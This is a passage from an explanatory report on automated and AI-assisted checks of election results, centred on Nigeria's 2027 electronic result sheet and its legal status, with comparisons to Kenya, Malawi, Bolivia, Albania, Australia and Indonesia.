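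The number of flags depends on a setting called contamination, the share of outliers to expect, in scikit-learn, the software library Mwadime used (*sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*). If the user enters 0.1, the software flags about 10 per cent of the rows it was trained on, even if every one is honest. If the user leaves the setting on automatic, the software flags every row that scores above 0.5, so the share depends on the data. Mwadime's account of the method doesn't give the value. A figure as uneven as 16.41 per cent suggests the automatic setting but does not prove it. Either way, the count shows how many rows passed a threshold set by the software or its user, not how many results were wrong.

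The choice of columns is also a problem, because the forest received raw totals instead of ratios such as turnout and could flag a station simply for being large. Mwadime also filled gaps in the data with the most common value in each column. If a station's registration figure was missing, the software could have compared its real votes with another station's number of voters, creating the kind of mismatch the study was meant to detect. The number of rows with a filled-in figure, out of 9,856, is worth checking.

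Mwadime had no confirmed cases of fraud or error to compare with the flags, so used a silhouette score, which measures whether rows lie closer to their own group than to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The isolation forest scored 0.40, compared with 0.21 and 0.18 for two other methods. But an isolation forest flags rows because they lie apart from the rest, so some separation between flagged and unflagged rows is to be expected.

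To measure accuracy, someone would have to check flagged and unflagged rows against the original ballots or sheets. If investigators checked 200 of each and found errors in 100 flagged rows and 2 unflagged ones, the method would be excellent. If they found errors in 10 and 8, it would be barely better than picking rows at random. The silhouette score would be 0.40 in both cases, because it doesn't use the results of these checks.

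### Edited sheets in Kenya and Malawi

Studies of result sheets look for visible faults rather than unusual totals. Warner and colleagues used the networks described in the previous section to search about 30,000 Kenyan forms for nine irregularities, including missing stamps, identical-looking signatures and edited results.

The researchers then tested whether the irregular forms favoured any candidate. If officials had edited forms to help a candidate, stations with edits should have had different results from similar stations without them. The differences were tiny. Turnout, for example, was 0.4 percentage points lower at stations with edits, and the candidates' shares hardly differed.

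Warner and colleagues had a second test because election observers were randomly assigned, and observers might deter fraud but would not prevent honest arithmetic mistakes. Across 1,727 observed stations, they found no meaningful effect on irregularities. They also examined 500 edited forms. Where the original entry was still legible, the median change to totals such as valid votes and rejected ballots was zero.

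This is good evidence against large-scale fraud through edited forms. It is weaker evidence on whether fraud affected the outcome, because Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a second round by fewer than 10,000 votes. That margin is about one vote for each of the roughly 9,600 edited forms, or a quarter of a percentage point at an average station. The published estimates of vote share are rounded to the nearest percentage point, so they would not show an effect that small.

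Edited result sheets helped to overturn Malawi's May 2019 presidential election. Peter Mutharika won with 38.57 per cent of the vote to Lazarus Chakwera's 35.41 per cent. Opponents pointed to sheets covered in correction fluid, and critics called it the "Tipp-Ex election". The High Court annulled the result because of widespread irregularities and breaches of the rules. It did not rule that anyone had stolen the election, though many people understood it that way.

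Ahlbäck and Jablonski hand-coded the scanned sheets from all 5,002 of the country's polling stations. They found edits on 71.8 per cent of the sheets they could analyse. Most edits were in rows for totals, such as valid votes and votes cast. An official would have to change a candidate's row to move votes, but no more than 10 per cent of sheets had an edit in any one candidate's row. Edits were also common in 2014, when 66 per cent of sheets had them.

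They looked for a benefit to Mutharika in several ways:

- They compared his votes on edited and unedited sheets within the same constituency.
- They compared the official figures with those that a Malawian civic group had recorded at about 4,700 stations before the sheets left.
- They checked whether his vote fell more in the 2020 rerun at stations whose 2019 sheets had edits.
- They compared groups of voters within the same station, which officials had divided by surname.

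None of these tests showed that edits helped Mutharika. The comparison with the civic group's figures is perhaps the most convincing, because officials who later altered sheets could not have altered the observers' notes.

A rule about crowding let the researchers test directly for honest error. Stations with more than 800 registered voters had to split them into separate streams, and the presiding officer had to add up the streams' results. A station with 810 voters should otherwise be much like one with 790, and a cheat has no obvious reason to prefer it. Edits were about 20 percentage points more common just above the cut-off, so the extra addition evidently caused many of them, though this doesn't show that every edit was innocent. Ahlbäck and Jablonski also cannot rule out ballot stuffing, small effects or other fraud that left no mark on the sheets.

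An automated check may have caused some of the edits. Malawi had introduced tallying software that blocked the entry of sheets with arithmetic errors. European Union observers reported that most sheets reaching the tally centres had numerical discrepancies and that staff could not enter them. Some presiding officers said that tally centre staff had altered sheets to fix errors found by the software or by auditors, whose job was to check the results, not the software. The 2014 figure suggests that officials would have edited many sheets anyway. Even so, although the system was meant to increase confidence, a correction made to get a sheet accepted by the software could look like tampering in court.

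Irregular sheets can also be signs of fraud. Ahlbäck and Jablonski cite Cantú's study of Mexico's 1988 election, which found alterations in about 30 per cent of polling station results, many of them consistent with fraud. In Afghanistan in 2010, Callen and Long compared polling station figures with the final results and found discrepancies in 78 per cent of cases. These discrepancies were good evidence of fraud only because they consistently favoured candidates with links to staff at the counting centres.

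### Bolivia in 2019

A dispute over an anomaly in Bolivia's October 2019 election contributed to the fall of President Evo Morales. He needed a ten-point lead to avoid a second round. The published preliminary count stopped on election night with his lead below ten points, and when it resumed the next day, the lead was just above ten. The Organization of American States, which was observing the election, called the change in trend hard to explain and later reported manipulation. Morales resigned in November after weeks of protest.

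Late results can depart from the trend of earlier ones when different places report at different times. The statistical argument assumed that they should continue it. Suppose the first 85 per cent of votes give a candidate a lead of 8 points, and the last 15 per cent, mostly from remote villages that support him, give him a lead of 25. His final lead is 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 25, or 10.55 points, which takes him over the threshold without anyone altering a vote.

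Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez reanalysed the count and found that region and the urban-rural divide explained most of the shift. They attributed the apparent late jump to errors in the observers' method. Williams and Curiel also found no statistical evidence of fraud in the shift. Warner and colleagues cite both studies and write that the organisation's report "may have mistakenly concluded" that Morales won through fraud. The replications badly damage the statistical claim, but they don't settle the organisation's other allegations, which concerned forged sheets and computer servers and need physical evidence.

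### Choosing what to inspect

Defenders of these methods can reply that a flag is only meant to help people choose what to inspect. This is reasonable, and it sets a much lower standard. Suppose a commission has time to inspect 5,000 sheets and 1 per cent of all sheets are wrong. A random selection would find about 50 wrong ones. If 5 per cent of flagged sheets are wrong, inspecting 5,000 of those would find about 250, five times as many, even though 95 per cent of the flags were false alarms. The last section's calculation suggests that such a high rate of false alarms is quite possible.

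A second-digit test gives one value for a whole set of results, so it might direct inspectors to a region or a party's votes but cannot pick out individual sheets. An isolation forest scores each row and can produce a ranked list. In Malawi, flagging every sheet with any edit would have sent almost three-quarters of the sheets to reviewers, too many to narrow the search much. Flagging edits in the candidates' rows would have been much more useful.

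The defence also depends on officials treating flags as unresolved until someone has inspected the sheets. Losing parties have little reason to wait for that, and voters may not wait either. In a 2020 survey that Ahlbäck and Jablonski cite, 61 per cent of Malawians thought the results announced in 2019 were inaccurate. If a commission publishes anomalies before anyone has checked them, people are likely to assume they are fraud.

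## What has Nigeria's electoral commission introduced for the 2027 elections?

Officials and press reports describe three automated checks on results for Nigeria's elections in January and February 2027. AI tools scan result records for discrepancies, document-processing software works on the link to the public results portal, and an electronic result sheet checks the figures polling officials type into the voter accreditation device. The commission has published little about them, so most public information comes from speeches, interviews and a National Assembly hearing. These sources differ on whether a polling official can overrule the software when it is wrong.

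### From an AI division to "auditing tools"

The commission approved an Artificial Intelligence Division on 22 May 2025. Its statement, reproduced in Arise News' *2027 INEC approves creation of AI department to check false narratives* (2025), listed the intended uses as data-driven decisions, risk detection, voter services and the distribution of materials, but not result sheets. The closest wording, quoted by Nairametrics (2025), was a promise of more credible elections through "predictive analytics, automation, and intelligent safeguards".

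In February 2026, the commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, announced an upgrade to the accreditation device, BVAS. Presiding officers would have to type in each party's score as well as photograph the result sheet, according to Political Economist's *INEC enhances BVAS system to prevent election result tampering*. Amupitan described collation as a greater threat to elections than voting at the polling units. A check at the polling unit can't stop someone from changing a total later, and the 2023 discrepancy in Rivers State arose above that level. But it can make the public copy of each sheet more reliable, which helps other people notice the change. They will have to add up the sheets themselves, because the portal will not show ward, local government or state results in 2027. The commission's ICT director, Lawrence Bayode, said in a report by allAfrica, "We have not built the system; we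 have not tested the system."

The commission tried the electronic sheet in governorship elections in Ekiti in June and Osun in August. Amupitan presented the commission's AI work in Ottawa on 10 September. On 24 September he told a conference of editors that the commission had begun deploying AI tools to find discrepancies in result records before final validation. *At Editors’ Conference, Amupitan Says INEC Deploying AI to Detect Result Errors* (Addeh, 2026) reports that every automated check would be subject to "human auditing and legal verification". "Auditing" here seems to mean that staff review what the software finds, rather than an audit of the tool itself.

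On 6 October Amupitan announced that the commission had integrated "automated AI auditing tools" into its verification of results, according to a statement quoted in the newspaper Leadership. Eight days later he pledged that the commission would never fully automate critical decisions such as collation, voter accreditation and candidate qualification. In the same speech, according to Ajayi, he said that AI *could* run statistical audits on uploaded result sheets.

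These accounts leave it unclear how much of the system exists. On 6 October the tools were described as already integrated, but on 14 October they sounded like a possibility. On 22 October Bayode described a check that EconoTimes' *Nigeria's INEC Director Describes AI Check for 2027 Election Results* (2026) calls "proposed". The Rio Times' *Nigeria's Election Body Cites AI Unit* (2026) reports that by 26 November the commission had not published the AI unit's tools, vendor or budget, or the name of its head. The claim that AI tools are already checking results therefore depends almost entirely on the chairman's statements.

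### Five principles and an unpublished policy

Amupitan gave five principles for the commission's use of AI in Ottawa, as Vanguard reports:

- human oversight;
- transparency and accountability;
- data protection and privacy;
- cybersecurity and risk management;
- operational value and public trust.

These give little detail, which an AI governance policy was supposed to supply. The policy was going through internal approval on 10 September, and the commission was still finalising it on 6 October. On 14 October, according to allAfrica, the commission was working on it with the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which advises election authorities. Amupitan's list of principles that day included public auditing, which is not among the five from Ottawa. The commission does not appear to have published the policy by early December, six weeks before the presidential election.

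INEC's older *Policy on Election Technology Acquisition and Deployment* (2025) took effect on 25 September 2025 and covers ordinary software as well as AI. Its section on AI is more specific than the five principles in some places. The commission must build in human verification "to prevent automated errors from impacting on the electoral process and outcomes", rigorously test AI used in collation, and periodically audit its models for bias. Before using any technology nationally, the commission must pilot it in a real election and approve a formal report on the pilot. The policy also calls for regular publication of audit findings.

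The published copy of this policy has blanks for the date and the former chairman's signature, and it cites the Electoral Act of 2022, which the 2026 Act replaced. These flaws make it harder for an outsider to insist that the commission follow the policy. They don't necessarily make it invalid, since it also relies on the commission's constitutional power to regulate its own procedure.

Ekiti and Osun could count as the required pilots. May Agbamuche-Mbu, a national commissioner, said the electronic sheet had worked there without hitches (Umoru, 2026, *INEC under fire in NASS*). Yet Mundx flagged nearly half of the polling units it covered in the two states, partly because of blurred sheets. The commission's software is supposed to reject unclear images. Perhaps that check wasn't running yet, or Mundx set a stricter standard. If the commission has written a formal report on the pilots, it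 should explain the difference.

Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, which International IDEA compiled from interviews with the commission's experts and from internal documents, describes the commission's plans more fully. The commission has proposed an AI oversight and ethics committee with members from civil society, separate from the committee that reviews its technology projects. It also favours "guided transparency", which means publishing the results of independent tests and explaining what its systems do, while limiting the technical details it releases. There is a reasonable case for limiting these details, since an official who knew the software's tolerance, for instance, could exploit it. But this does not justify withholding the procedure for a flagged sheet, because knowing who must witness a correction would help a cheat very little.

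### Three systems, or fewer

It is unclear from the reports whether the AI auditing tools and the electronic result sheet are separate systems. Pulse Nigeria links the October auditing tools to the results management process that Amupitan had mentioned in September. According to International IDEA's profile of Nigeria, AI in that process checks that the result on the polling unit's sheet matches the figure submitted to the portal, before the first level of collation. The electronic result sheet makes much the same comparison, so it and the auditing tools could be largely the same system.

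Ajayi's report of the October speech suggests otherwise. It describes AI that would examine sheets after officials had uploaded them through the electronic form. The AI would look for faulty arithmetic, poor images and "atypical entry patterns", and send what it found for administrative review. This would be a second layer of checks, including some anomaly detection, and a flag would not stop an upload.

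The document processing is the least clear of the three. Atiku Abubakar, the opposition candidate, referred to it in a letter he made public on 19 November. According to *2027 Elections* (Dada, 2026), the letter responded to an announced plan to add AI and "intelligent document processing" to the link between the portal and the commission's Data Verification and Authentication System (DIVAS). This account is second-hand, through a political opponent, and it is unclear from it how the software relates to the other checks. The term usually refers to software that extracts text and figures from images, so this could be the component that reads the handwriting for the electronic sheet.

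If software reads the figures on result sheets, where it runs affects how soon it can flag a mismatch. Wilfred Ifogah, a deputy director at the commission, said the BVAS device itself can read the figures, according to the news site Newstrends. A device that reads handwriting by itself can flag a mismatch in a village with no network while the party agents are still there. If the software runs on a server, the flag may not appear until the device reconnects. By then the agents may have gone home, and the paper sheet may be on its way to the collation centre.

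### The electronic result sheet, step by step

The electronic result sheet, Form eEC8A (also written e-EC8A and EEC8A in newspapers), is the best documented of the checks. Bayode explained it at a meeting in Abuja on 17 November. *INEC and the 2027 Booby Traps*, a newspaper column (Adeniyi, 2026), describes the procedure from Bayode's slides and speech text. In its example, the paper form shows 120 votes for one party and the official types 119. If the other two parties on the sheet have 90 and 30 votes, the total on paper is 240.

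1. The presiding officer counts the ballots, completes the paper Form EC8A and photographs it with the BVAS device.
2. The software rejects the photograph if it is unclear and checks that the sheet belongs to that polling unit.
3. The officer types the figures into the electronic form, but enters 119 instead of 120.
4. The software compares the typed figures with the photograph and flags the difference. It also runs arithmetic checks, and the typed scores now add up to 239 instead of 240.
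5. The software compares the accreditation figure with the device's own record.
6. The officer resolves the mismatch, and the result goes up to the portal. If there is no network, it stays pending and uploads later.

The officer can easily resolve this by checking the paper, which shows 120, and correcting the typed figure before uploading the result. The electronic sheet is good at catching typing errors like this early.

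The same flag could also appear because the software misread a handwritten 120 as 119. The typed figure of 120 would then be right and the flag a false alarm. Or the count may have been 119, and the officer wrote 120 on the paper by mistake but typed the true figure. Changing the typed figure to 120 would then clear the flag but publish a wrong result. The right correction is to amend the paper, which the officer and the agents may already have signed. In Malawi, corrections like that later looked like fraud, so the procedure should specify who may amend a signed sheet at this stage and who must initial the change.

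Checking that the sheet belongs to the polling unit also depends on an accurate list of units. In November the portal listed 176,846 units, while the commission's official figure was 177,299. allAfrica reports that Mundx compared the commission's November directory with a copy from August and found 453 additional units, all in Delta State, and new codes for 366 existing units. If a device still holds an old code, the software could reject a valid sheet as belonging to the wrong unit.

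### Block or override

Several officials have said that the system blocks results that fail its checks. Ifogah said that the device rejects the entry and blocks the upload if the typed figures do not match the sheet. Victoria Eta-Messi, the director of voter education, gave a similar account but added that officials could review and correct genuine mistakes. On 2 December Amupitan said that the system "blocks upload at the source" if the figures fail basic arithmetic or the votes exceed the accredited voters, according to *2027 Elections* (Umoru and Ajayi, 2026).

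Bayode acknowledged that the software can misread unclear handwriting. He said that in such cases the presiding officer may override the flag and proceed after verifying the entry.

These accounts are partly compatible. Amupitan was talking about arithmetic, which involves no handwriting once an officer has typed the numbers, and Bayode's exception was for misread handwriting. A sensible design might block over-voting outright but allow overrides for misreadings. But Ifogah and Eta-Messi said the block applies to differences between the typed figures and the paper, which is where misreadings occur. They may have left out the exception. Published instructions would settle the matter, but on 4 December Atiku was still asking the commission for them.

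In the example, suppose the software misreads the 120 on the paper as 126. When the officer types 120, the software flags a mismatch. If the officer then types 126, the scores add up to 246 and no longer match the total of 240. Changing the total to 246 creates another mismatch with the paper. Under a hard block, no typed figures would get this correct sheet onto the portal. A second photograph might help, unless the problem is the handwriting. In the earlier worked example, with each digit read at 99.5 per cent accuracy, the software misread about 16,700 correct sheets, and a hard block would hold up all of them.

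An override solves this problem but could also let fraud through. Suppose a dishonest officer types 180, 30 and 30 instead of 120, 90 and 30. The total is still 240, so the entry passes every arithmetic rule, and only the comparison with the photograph reveals the change. If the officer can claim that the handwriting was unclear and proceed, the false figures are accepted despite the mismatch. The photograph on the portal would still show the true figures, so the officer would gain very little if nobody relied on the typed ones. But if a collation officer or a news organisation took the typed figures as the result, 60 votes would move from one party to another.

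With a hard block, the software's check determines whether a sheet reaches the public, while with an override the presiding officer makes the final decision. Neither arrangement, as officials have described it, lets party agents or a second official decide anything. Adeniyi had seen no published protocol on what "verifying" means, who must witness it, whether agents must countersign a correction, or how long a result may stay pending.

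The presiding officer may also be inexperienced. The commission needs 1,414,768 temporary staff for the two election days, according to Adeniyi, and most will be young graduates on national service who have never worked at an election. They will type in the results at the end of a long day, often in the dark. Adeniyi also worries about how it will look when an official announces the result, signs the sheet and then starts entering numbers into a device. Agents who have been told for months to protect their party's votes may well think the official is changing them.

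Letting a person override the software would fit the commission's promises better. The 2025 policy requires human verification to prevent automated errors from affecting the process, and such an error would affect it if the software kept a valid sheet off the portal and no person could release it. The pledge against fully automating critical decisions is less clear, because Amupitan could reply that the paper sheet still goes to collation, so the software has not decided the result.

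### Officers with authorised access

The commission already has a better procedure for its voter register, where people decide how to handle the software's flags. The system records the time of each decision and the name of the officer who made it, and voters can appeal, according to International IDEA's profile. The same arrangement would suit result sheets. A log could show, for example, that one local government area had fifty times as many overrides as its neighbours. The Rio Times' *Nigeria Poll Body Pledges to Keep Vote Data* (2026) reports that the commission has promised to keep the metadata of uploaded results "intact". Metadata can show when, where and from which device an officer sent a sheet, but not necessarily that the officer had dismissed a flag first.

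The register also shows that authorised users can defeat a system. After the commission put its preliminary register online on 26 October 2026, Nigerians found photographs that looked computer-generated, including some from Etsako West in Edo State. According to an opinion column in the Nigerian Tribune, Bayode confirmed on television four days later that some were AI-generated, and said that registration officers had used their authorised access to enter questionable records. The commission says that its software had already flagged suspicious records. If so, the automated check worked reasonably well, and the failure lay with the officers and whoever was supposed to supervise them.

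Nobody outside the commission knows how many photographs are false. Atiku said that more than 20 million might be, almost a fifth of the register (Dada, 2026, *Atiku Demands INEC Forensic Audit Over Alleged 20 Million AI-Generated Voter Images*). He is a candidate, so his allegation needs evidence. A commission official said at a public discussion covered by allAfrica that the register shrank from more than 103 million entries to slightly above 100 million after complaints. But that reduction includes fictitious names and multiple registrations, some of them many years old.

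Passwords and encryption protect the result from outsiders, but not from the presiding officer, who is authorised to enter it on a BVAS device.

### The legal dispute

The Electoral Act names Form EC8A but does not mention an electronic version. At a hearing on election preparations on 30 November, Clement Nwankwo, who heads the policy group PLAC, told a joint committee of the National Assembly that the electronic form was "unknown to law" and that a commission guideline could not override the Act. Senator Abdulaziz Yar'Adua, the committee's vice-chairman, also asked about the form's legal status. Agbamuche-Mbu, who represented Amupitan, conceded that the Act does not mention the form and defended it as a guideline to prevent over-voting. According to allAfrica, Amupitan's position was that the form is strictly a verification tool and the paper Form EC8A remains the primary document.

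The following day, Amupitan told party leaders that sections 47(2), 60(1) and 60(3) of the Act allow both physical and electronic copies of Form EC8A, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *Atiku asks INEC to clarify legal status of Form EEC8A*. This goes further than the answer at the hearing. A verification tool has no standing of its own, but a party could present an electronic copy of the result sheet in court.

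Nwankwo's broadest point is probably too strong. Section 60(1) refers to a form that the commission prescribes, section 73(1) lets the commission determine the forms for an election, and section 151 lets it issue regulations and guidelines. According to allAfrica's analysis, the form isn't unlawful merely because the Act doesn't name it, but it could be unlawful if it changed the conditions for accepting or rejecting a result.

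A hard block on sending results might conflict with the Act. Under section 60(3), the presiding officer "shall electronically transmit" the result once the paper form has the necessary signatures and stamp. The Act does not require software to approve the figures first, so if the device blocks a signed and stamped sheet, a guideline is preventing something the Act requires. The commission could answer that it is only setting the technical procedure for sending, much as it chooses which device to use. That defence is plausible when the device requires a clearer photograph, but weaker when a false alarm keeps a correct result off the portal indefinitely.

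#### What happens to a result that the software holds back?

The Act provides for one kind of failed transmission. If the result cannot be sent to the portal "as a result of communication failure", the paper form remains the primary source for collation and declaration, according to the text quoted in *Landmines in Electoral Act Ahead of 2027 Polls* (Iriekpen, 2026). Adeniyi asks whether it counts as a communication failure when a device blocks the upload of a mismatched result.

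In ordinary language, it is not a communication failure when the software rejects figures sent over a working network. The clause's history gives this reading some support. When the Senate added the exception in February 2026, the version read out in the chamber applied whenever transmission failed and became "difficult", according to *Fresh Twist as Senate Approves Electronic, Manual Transmission of Election Results* (Dada, 2026). The Act instead uses the terms "communication failure" and "impossible". If the report of the Senate's wording is accurate, lawmakers narrowed the exception before it became law.

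Under the narrow reading, the Act has no rule for handling a blocked result. The broad reading would let an officer keep a sheet off the portal by typing a wrong figure, letting the device refuse it and reporting a failed transmission. An officer who wilfully frustrates electronic transmission faces six months in prison, a fine of 500,000 naira or both, but prosecutors would have to prove that the officer typed the wrong figure on purpose. An honest officer who cannot clear a false alarm might fear the same charge.

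A blocked upload should not by itself cause anyone to lose their vote. Festus Okoye, a former national commissioner, distinguishes uploading to the portal under section 60(3) from transmitting results to the next collation level under section 60(5), according to *Independent Results Tabulation Can't Replace Statutory Collation* (Akoje, 2026). TheNigeriaLawyer reports a similar argument from him. On this reading, the paper result can still go to the ward and be counted there. But verification would be weaker, because the collation officer and the public would have no image from the polling unit to compare with the paper.

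#### Which version counts?

The Nigeria Civil Society Situation Room and allied civic groups fear that one polling unit's result could exist in four versions, according to Adeniyi. His own list begins with the paper form, its image on the portal, the copy on the BVAS device and the typed electronic form. Okechukwu Ibeanu, another former national commissioner, has questioned the use of AI to extract results from Form EC8A, according to the Nigerian Tribune column. The column also raises the questions of which record prevails if the extracted figures differ from the sheet, and who investigates.

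The image on the portal and the copy on the device are little cause for concern, because both should show the same sheet at the same moment. They usefully preserve what was on the paper before it left the polling unit. The typed form can contain new mistakes because someone has to produce it separately. If software also extracts figures from the image, that adds a fifth version with its own errors.

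The commission says that the paper prevails. This works in the original example, where the typed form shows 119 and both the paper and its image show 120, so the ward officer should enter 120. But if someone alters the paper on the way to the ward so that it shows 180, while the image and the typed form both show 120, a rule that always puts paper first would favour the altered figure. The Act requires collation officers to compare the paper with the transmitted result, which should expose the change, but Iriekpen argues that the Act sets no clear order between digital and manual records when they differ. At the hearing, Oluwafeni John, head of research at the Kimpact Development Initiative, a Nigerian civic group, asked for a mechanism to reconcile the two forms. A useful mechanism would treat the signed sheet, as it was at the polling unit, as the result and use the image as evidence of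 what it showed.

In a statement on 4 December, Atiku demanded that the commission withdraw the electronic form and asked whether an entry on it could be used to reject votes recorded on paper (Okocha, 2026, *Atiku to INEC*). A typing error could cause this. Suppose a unit has 245 accredited voters and 240 votes on paper, but the officer types 250. The device would report over-voting, and the Act requires cancellation for over-voting. Since only 240 people voted, the officer should correct the entry and leave the result alone. The commission's description of the form as a verification tool implies the same answer, but officials would need written instructions to that effect on election night.

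## What happened when other election authorities used automated checks?

Few electoral commissions besides Nigeria's use AI on election results. More use it for other work, and *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025) reports that nearly one in three electoral authorities already use AI in some form. Fernández Gibaja heads the digital programme at International IDEA, which has run discussions and training for authorities from more than 70 countries.

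International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* reports that a third of participating organisations said they used AI in election work. The figure probably comes from surveys at five regional workshops, which civil society groups attended as well as election commissions. Nearly half of the participants rated their own understanding of AI as low. Organisations that send people to an AI workshop may not be typical, so the share among all the world's election commissions could be higher or lower.

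International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* uses a broad definition of AI that includes Nigeria's voter accreditation device. Election commissions in Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Balkans also reported using AI for results management, but the article gives no number and describes current uses as limited.

Three country profiles from Arizona State University give a better idea of what most of this AI does. Mexico's National Electoral Institute receives as many as 2,000 letters a day and uses AI to sort them and draft replies. Its legal department reviews every reply before sending it. The Philippine commission surveyed more than a thousand of its staff in 2025 and found that nearly half used AI in their daily work, for tasks such as drafting memos and summarising reports. The commission also monitored social media with AI-supported software. Pakistan's commission is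 developing AI that uses family trees to check the voter roll. It also has software that tabulates and transmits results, but the profile does not describe it as AI.

None of these three profiles mentions AI that checks results. Mistakes in the work they describe usually do little harm, because a lawyer can correct a badly drafted letter before anyone outside sees it.

More commissions may soon consider riskier uses. Fernández Gibaja reports that vendors had already approached more than 60 per cent of the authorities his programme worked with. Yet fewer than one in five workshop respondents said their organisation had its own ethical or human rights review for new technology.

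### Albania's trial beside a manual count

Albania tested image-analysis software on real ballots in 2025, when five municipalities held elections for mayor. In one of the five, the election commission ran the software alongside the manual count. Polling staff held each ballot up to the system, which scanned it and recorded the vote. The software therefore counted the ballots a second time rather than checking a result sheet. Albanian law requires a trial like this in 3 per cent of a district's polling stations before the commission can adopt a new voting technology. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* reports that 3 per cent of polling locations took part.

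The software was meant to speed up the count, and it worked well at first. But the staff were tired by the time they started tabulating, and they hurried. If someone showed a ballot too briefly, the software recorded the vote twice. According to Arizona State University's profile of Albania, this stopped only after the commission assigned people to make sure the staff held up each ballot for long enough.

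The software also missed valid votes. It could fail to register a ballot because of a slightly oversized tick, which a person would have accepted. The problem grew worse during the night, and International IDEA's two accounts give different causes. According to the profile, handling the ballots wore away lines on the tables that the software relied on. According to the later article, the markings on the ballots grew faint. New tape would repair a line on a table, but if handling had rubbed out voters' marks, a recount by hand could miss those votes too. The profile's version is perhaps more likely, because it is more detailed and pen marks don't usually fade in an evening.

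By the end of the trial, the software's output had a "near 100 percent congruence" with the manual count. This is encouraging, but matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. If a candidate has 200 ballots and the software counts six of them twice and misses another six, the total is still 200. Only a comparison of individual ballots would reveal the twelve errors. Supervisors also changed how staff used the system during the trial, so the final match reflects both the software and close supervision.

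Party representatives encouraged the commission to delay releasing the software's results, to avoid creating distrust in the technology. Because a manual count was under way, a delay did voters very little harm.

The commission is still interested in using AI. In Euronews Albania's *Artificial Intelligence in the 2027 Elections*, the State Election Commissioner, Ilirjan Celibashi, said that AI would be most useful in counting and evaluating ballots, but would not replace the people who count them. The commission is drafting a strategy, including staff training, for 2027 and beyond. The law requires it to hold a public hearing, open to parties, journalists and voters, before it tests another system.

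### Australia's double capture of Senate ballots

Australia's software also reads ballots, but a second operator types in every preference without seeing the earlier data, as described in the section on accuracy. Voters for the Senate, the upper house, rank parties or candidates by number. The commission calculates how these preferences flow between candidates only after staff have entered them by hand, according to Arizona State University's profile of Australia.

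This provides much more human oversight than a review of flagged ballots would, because a person works on every paper, including those that the software misreads with high confidence. The known problems are small. EY's audit of the tool found mismatches on fewer than one paper in 200. The drawback is the labour required, which a commission with fewer staff or a tighter deadline might not be able to manage.

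The profile describes the scanner as "rule-based" and does not count it as AI, so the commission can say that it keeps AI out of counting and tabulation. Under Juneja's wide definition, software that reads handwritten numbers could well be AI, and the commission's boundary would then look less clear. The label matters because Australian government agencies must publish statements about the AI tools they use, as International IDEA notes. Those statements might omit software that an agency classifies as something else. An omission would matter little in this case, since the commission publishes a description of its Senate procedure anyway.

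The recent interest in AI has not changed the scanning procedure. The commission is writing an AI strategy, and staff must complete an assurance assessment before senior managers will approve a new AI tool. So far it has approved AI mainly for writing code and for office work.

### Indonesia's misread totals

In Indonesia's election on 14 February 2024, staff at each of the 823,236 polling stations photographed the handwritten result sheet with an app called Sirekap, which converted the handwriting into numbers. The General Elections Commission (KPU) published the images and the numbers on its website before anyone had checked the numbers. The official result came from a separate collation at successive levels, so Sirekap's figures had no legal force.

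There were good reasons for building the Sirekap app. In 2019, people typed in the figures by hand, and polling staff manually copied documents for every party witness. A KPU official told the Constitutional Court of Indonesia that with Sirekap, staff could take a photograph and give each witness a digital copy.

Errors appeared within hours. The website showed 884 votes for Prabowo Subianto instead of 84, and 817 for Ganjar Pranowo instead of 17, according to an article reposted by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2024). The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that the total at some stations exceeded the number of registered voters. A simple check comparing the two numbers would have caught these totals. Either Sirekap did not run such a check, or figures that failed it still went online.

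The staff who could most easily correct a misreading were not allowed to. A commissioner explained in another article on the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network site that polling officials could flag a wrong number, but only the KPU's regency and municipal offices could change it. One advantage over the override planned in Nigeria is that a dishonest polling officer cannot approve a false figure alone. But people who had not been at the count had to correct errors from all over the country, and the wrong numbers stayed on the website until they did.

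VOI's *KPU Affirms Sirekap Is Not Closed To The Public Knowing The Results* reports that on 17 February the Elections Supervisory Agency, Bawaslu, advised the commission to stop displaying the figures but keep uploading the images. This would have kept the useful part of the system, since the images still showed what officials had written. Three days later a commissioner said that the public could still access Sirekap.

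#### How many sheets were wrong?

The KPU's published error counts differ widely. VOI's *KPU Chairman Concerning Misinput In Sirekap* reports that the commission had found misread figures at 2,325 polling stations, or 0.3 per cent of the total, and that its chairman, Hasyim Asy'ari, apologised for them. The commission also counted 4,167 stations with discrepancies in the legislative election. But VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024) reports that by 27 February it had corrected the presidential figures for 154,541 stations, almost 19 per cent. The first count evidently included only a small part of the problem, perhaps because many sheets had not yet arrived, as only 29 per cent of stations had sent data on the first day.

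The largest figure fits the evidence of the KPU's own expert. Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo told the Constitutional Court of Indonesia that the software's accuracy was nominally 99 per cent, but at best 93 per cent in practice. Suppose he meant that the software read 93 per cent of the candidates' totals correctly. There were three pairs of candidates for president and vice-president, so the chance of reading a whole sheet correctly, if errors were independent, was:

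0.93^3 = 0.80

About 20 per cent of sheets would then contain an error, close to the 19 per cent that the KPU corrected. Kisworo did not specify whether his figure applied to digits, totals or sheets, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, he was a witness for the KPU, so he had little reason to exaggerate the software's faults.

JagaSuara, a monitoring movement, independently compared the website's presidential figures with the result sheets. On 2 April it announced that it had found errors at about 19,000 stations, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS*. The commission had corrected 3,075 of these and left 16,095 uncorrected, even though it had already declared the official result. JagaSuara may have counted far fewer stations than the commission did because it mainly recorded errors that remained after the commission's earlier corrections.

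JagaSuara also measured how the errors affected each pair of candidates:

| Candidates | Votes added in error | Votes removed in error | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anies–Muhaimin | 493,276 (3,624 cases) | 78,740 (4,272 cases) | +414,536 |
| Prabowo–Gibran | 472,155 (3,948 cases) | 329,680 (6,806 cases) | +142,475 |
| Ganjar–Mahfud | 394,990 (3,460 cases) | 32,757 (2,723 cases) | +362,233 |

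The net figure for Anies and Muhaimin is the first column minus the second. Rumah Pemilu gives 324,536, which doesn't match its other two numbers and may be a misprint.

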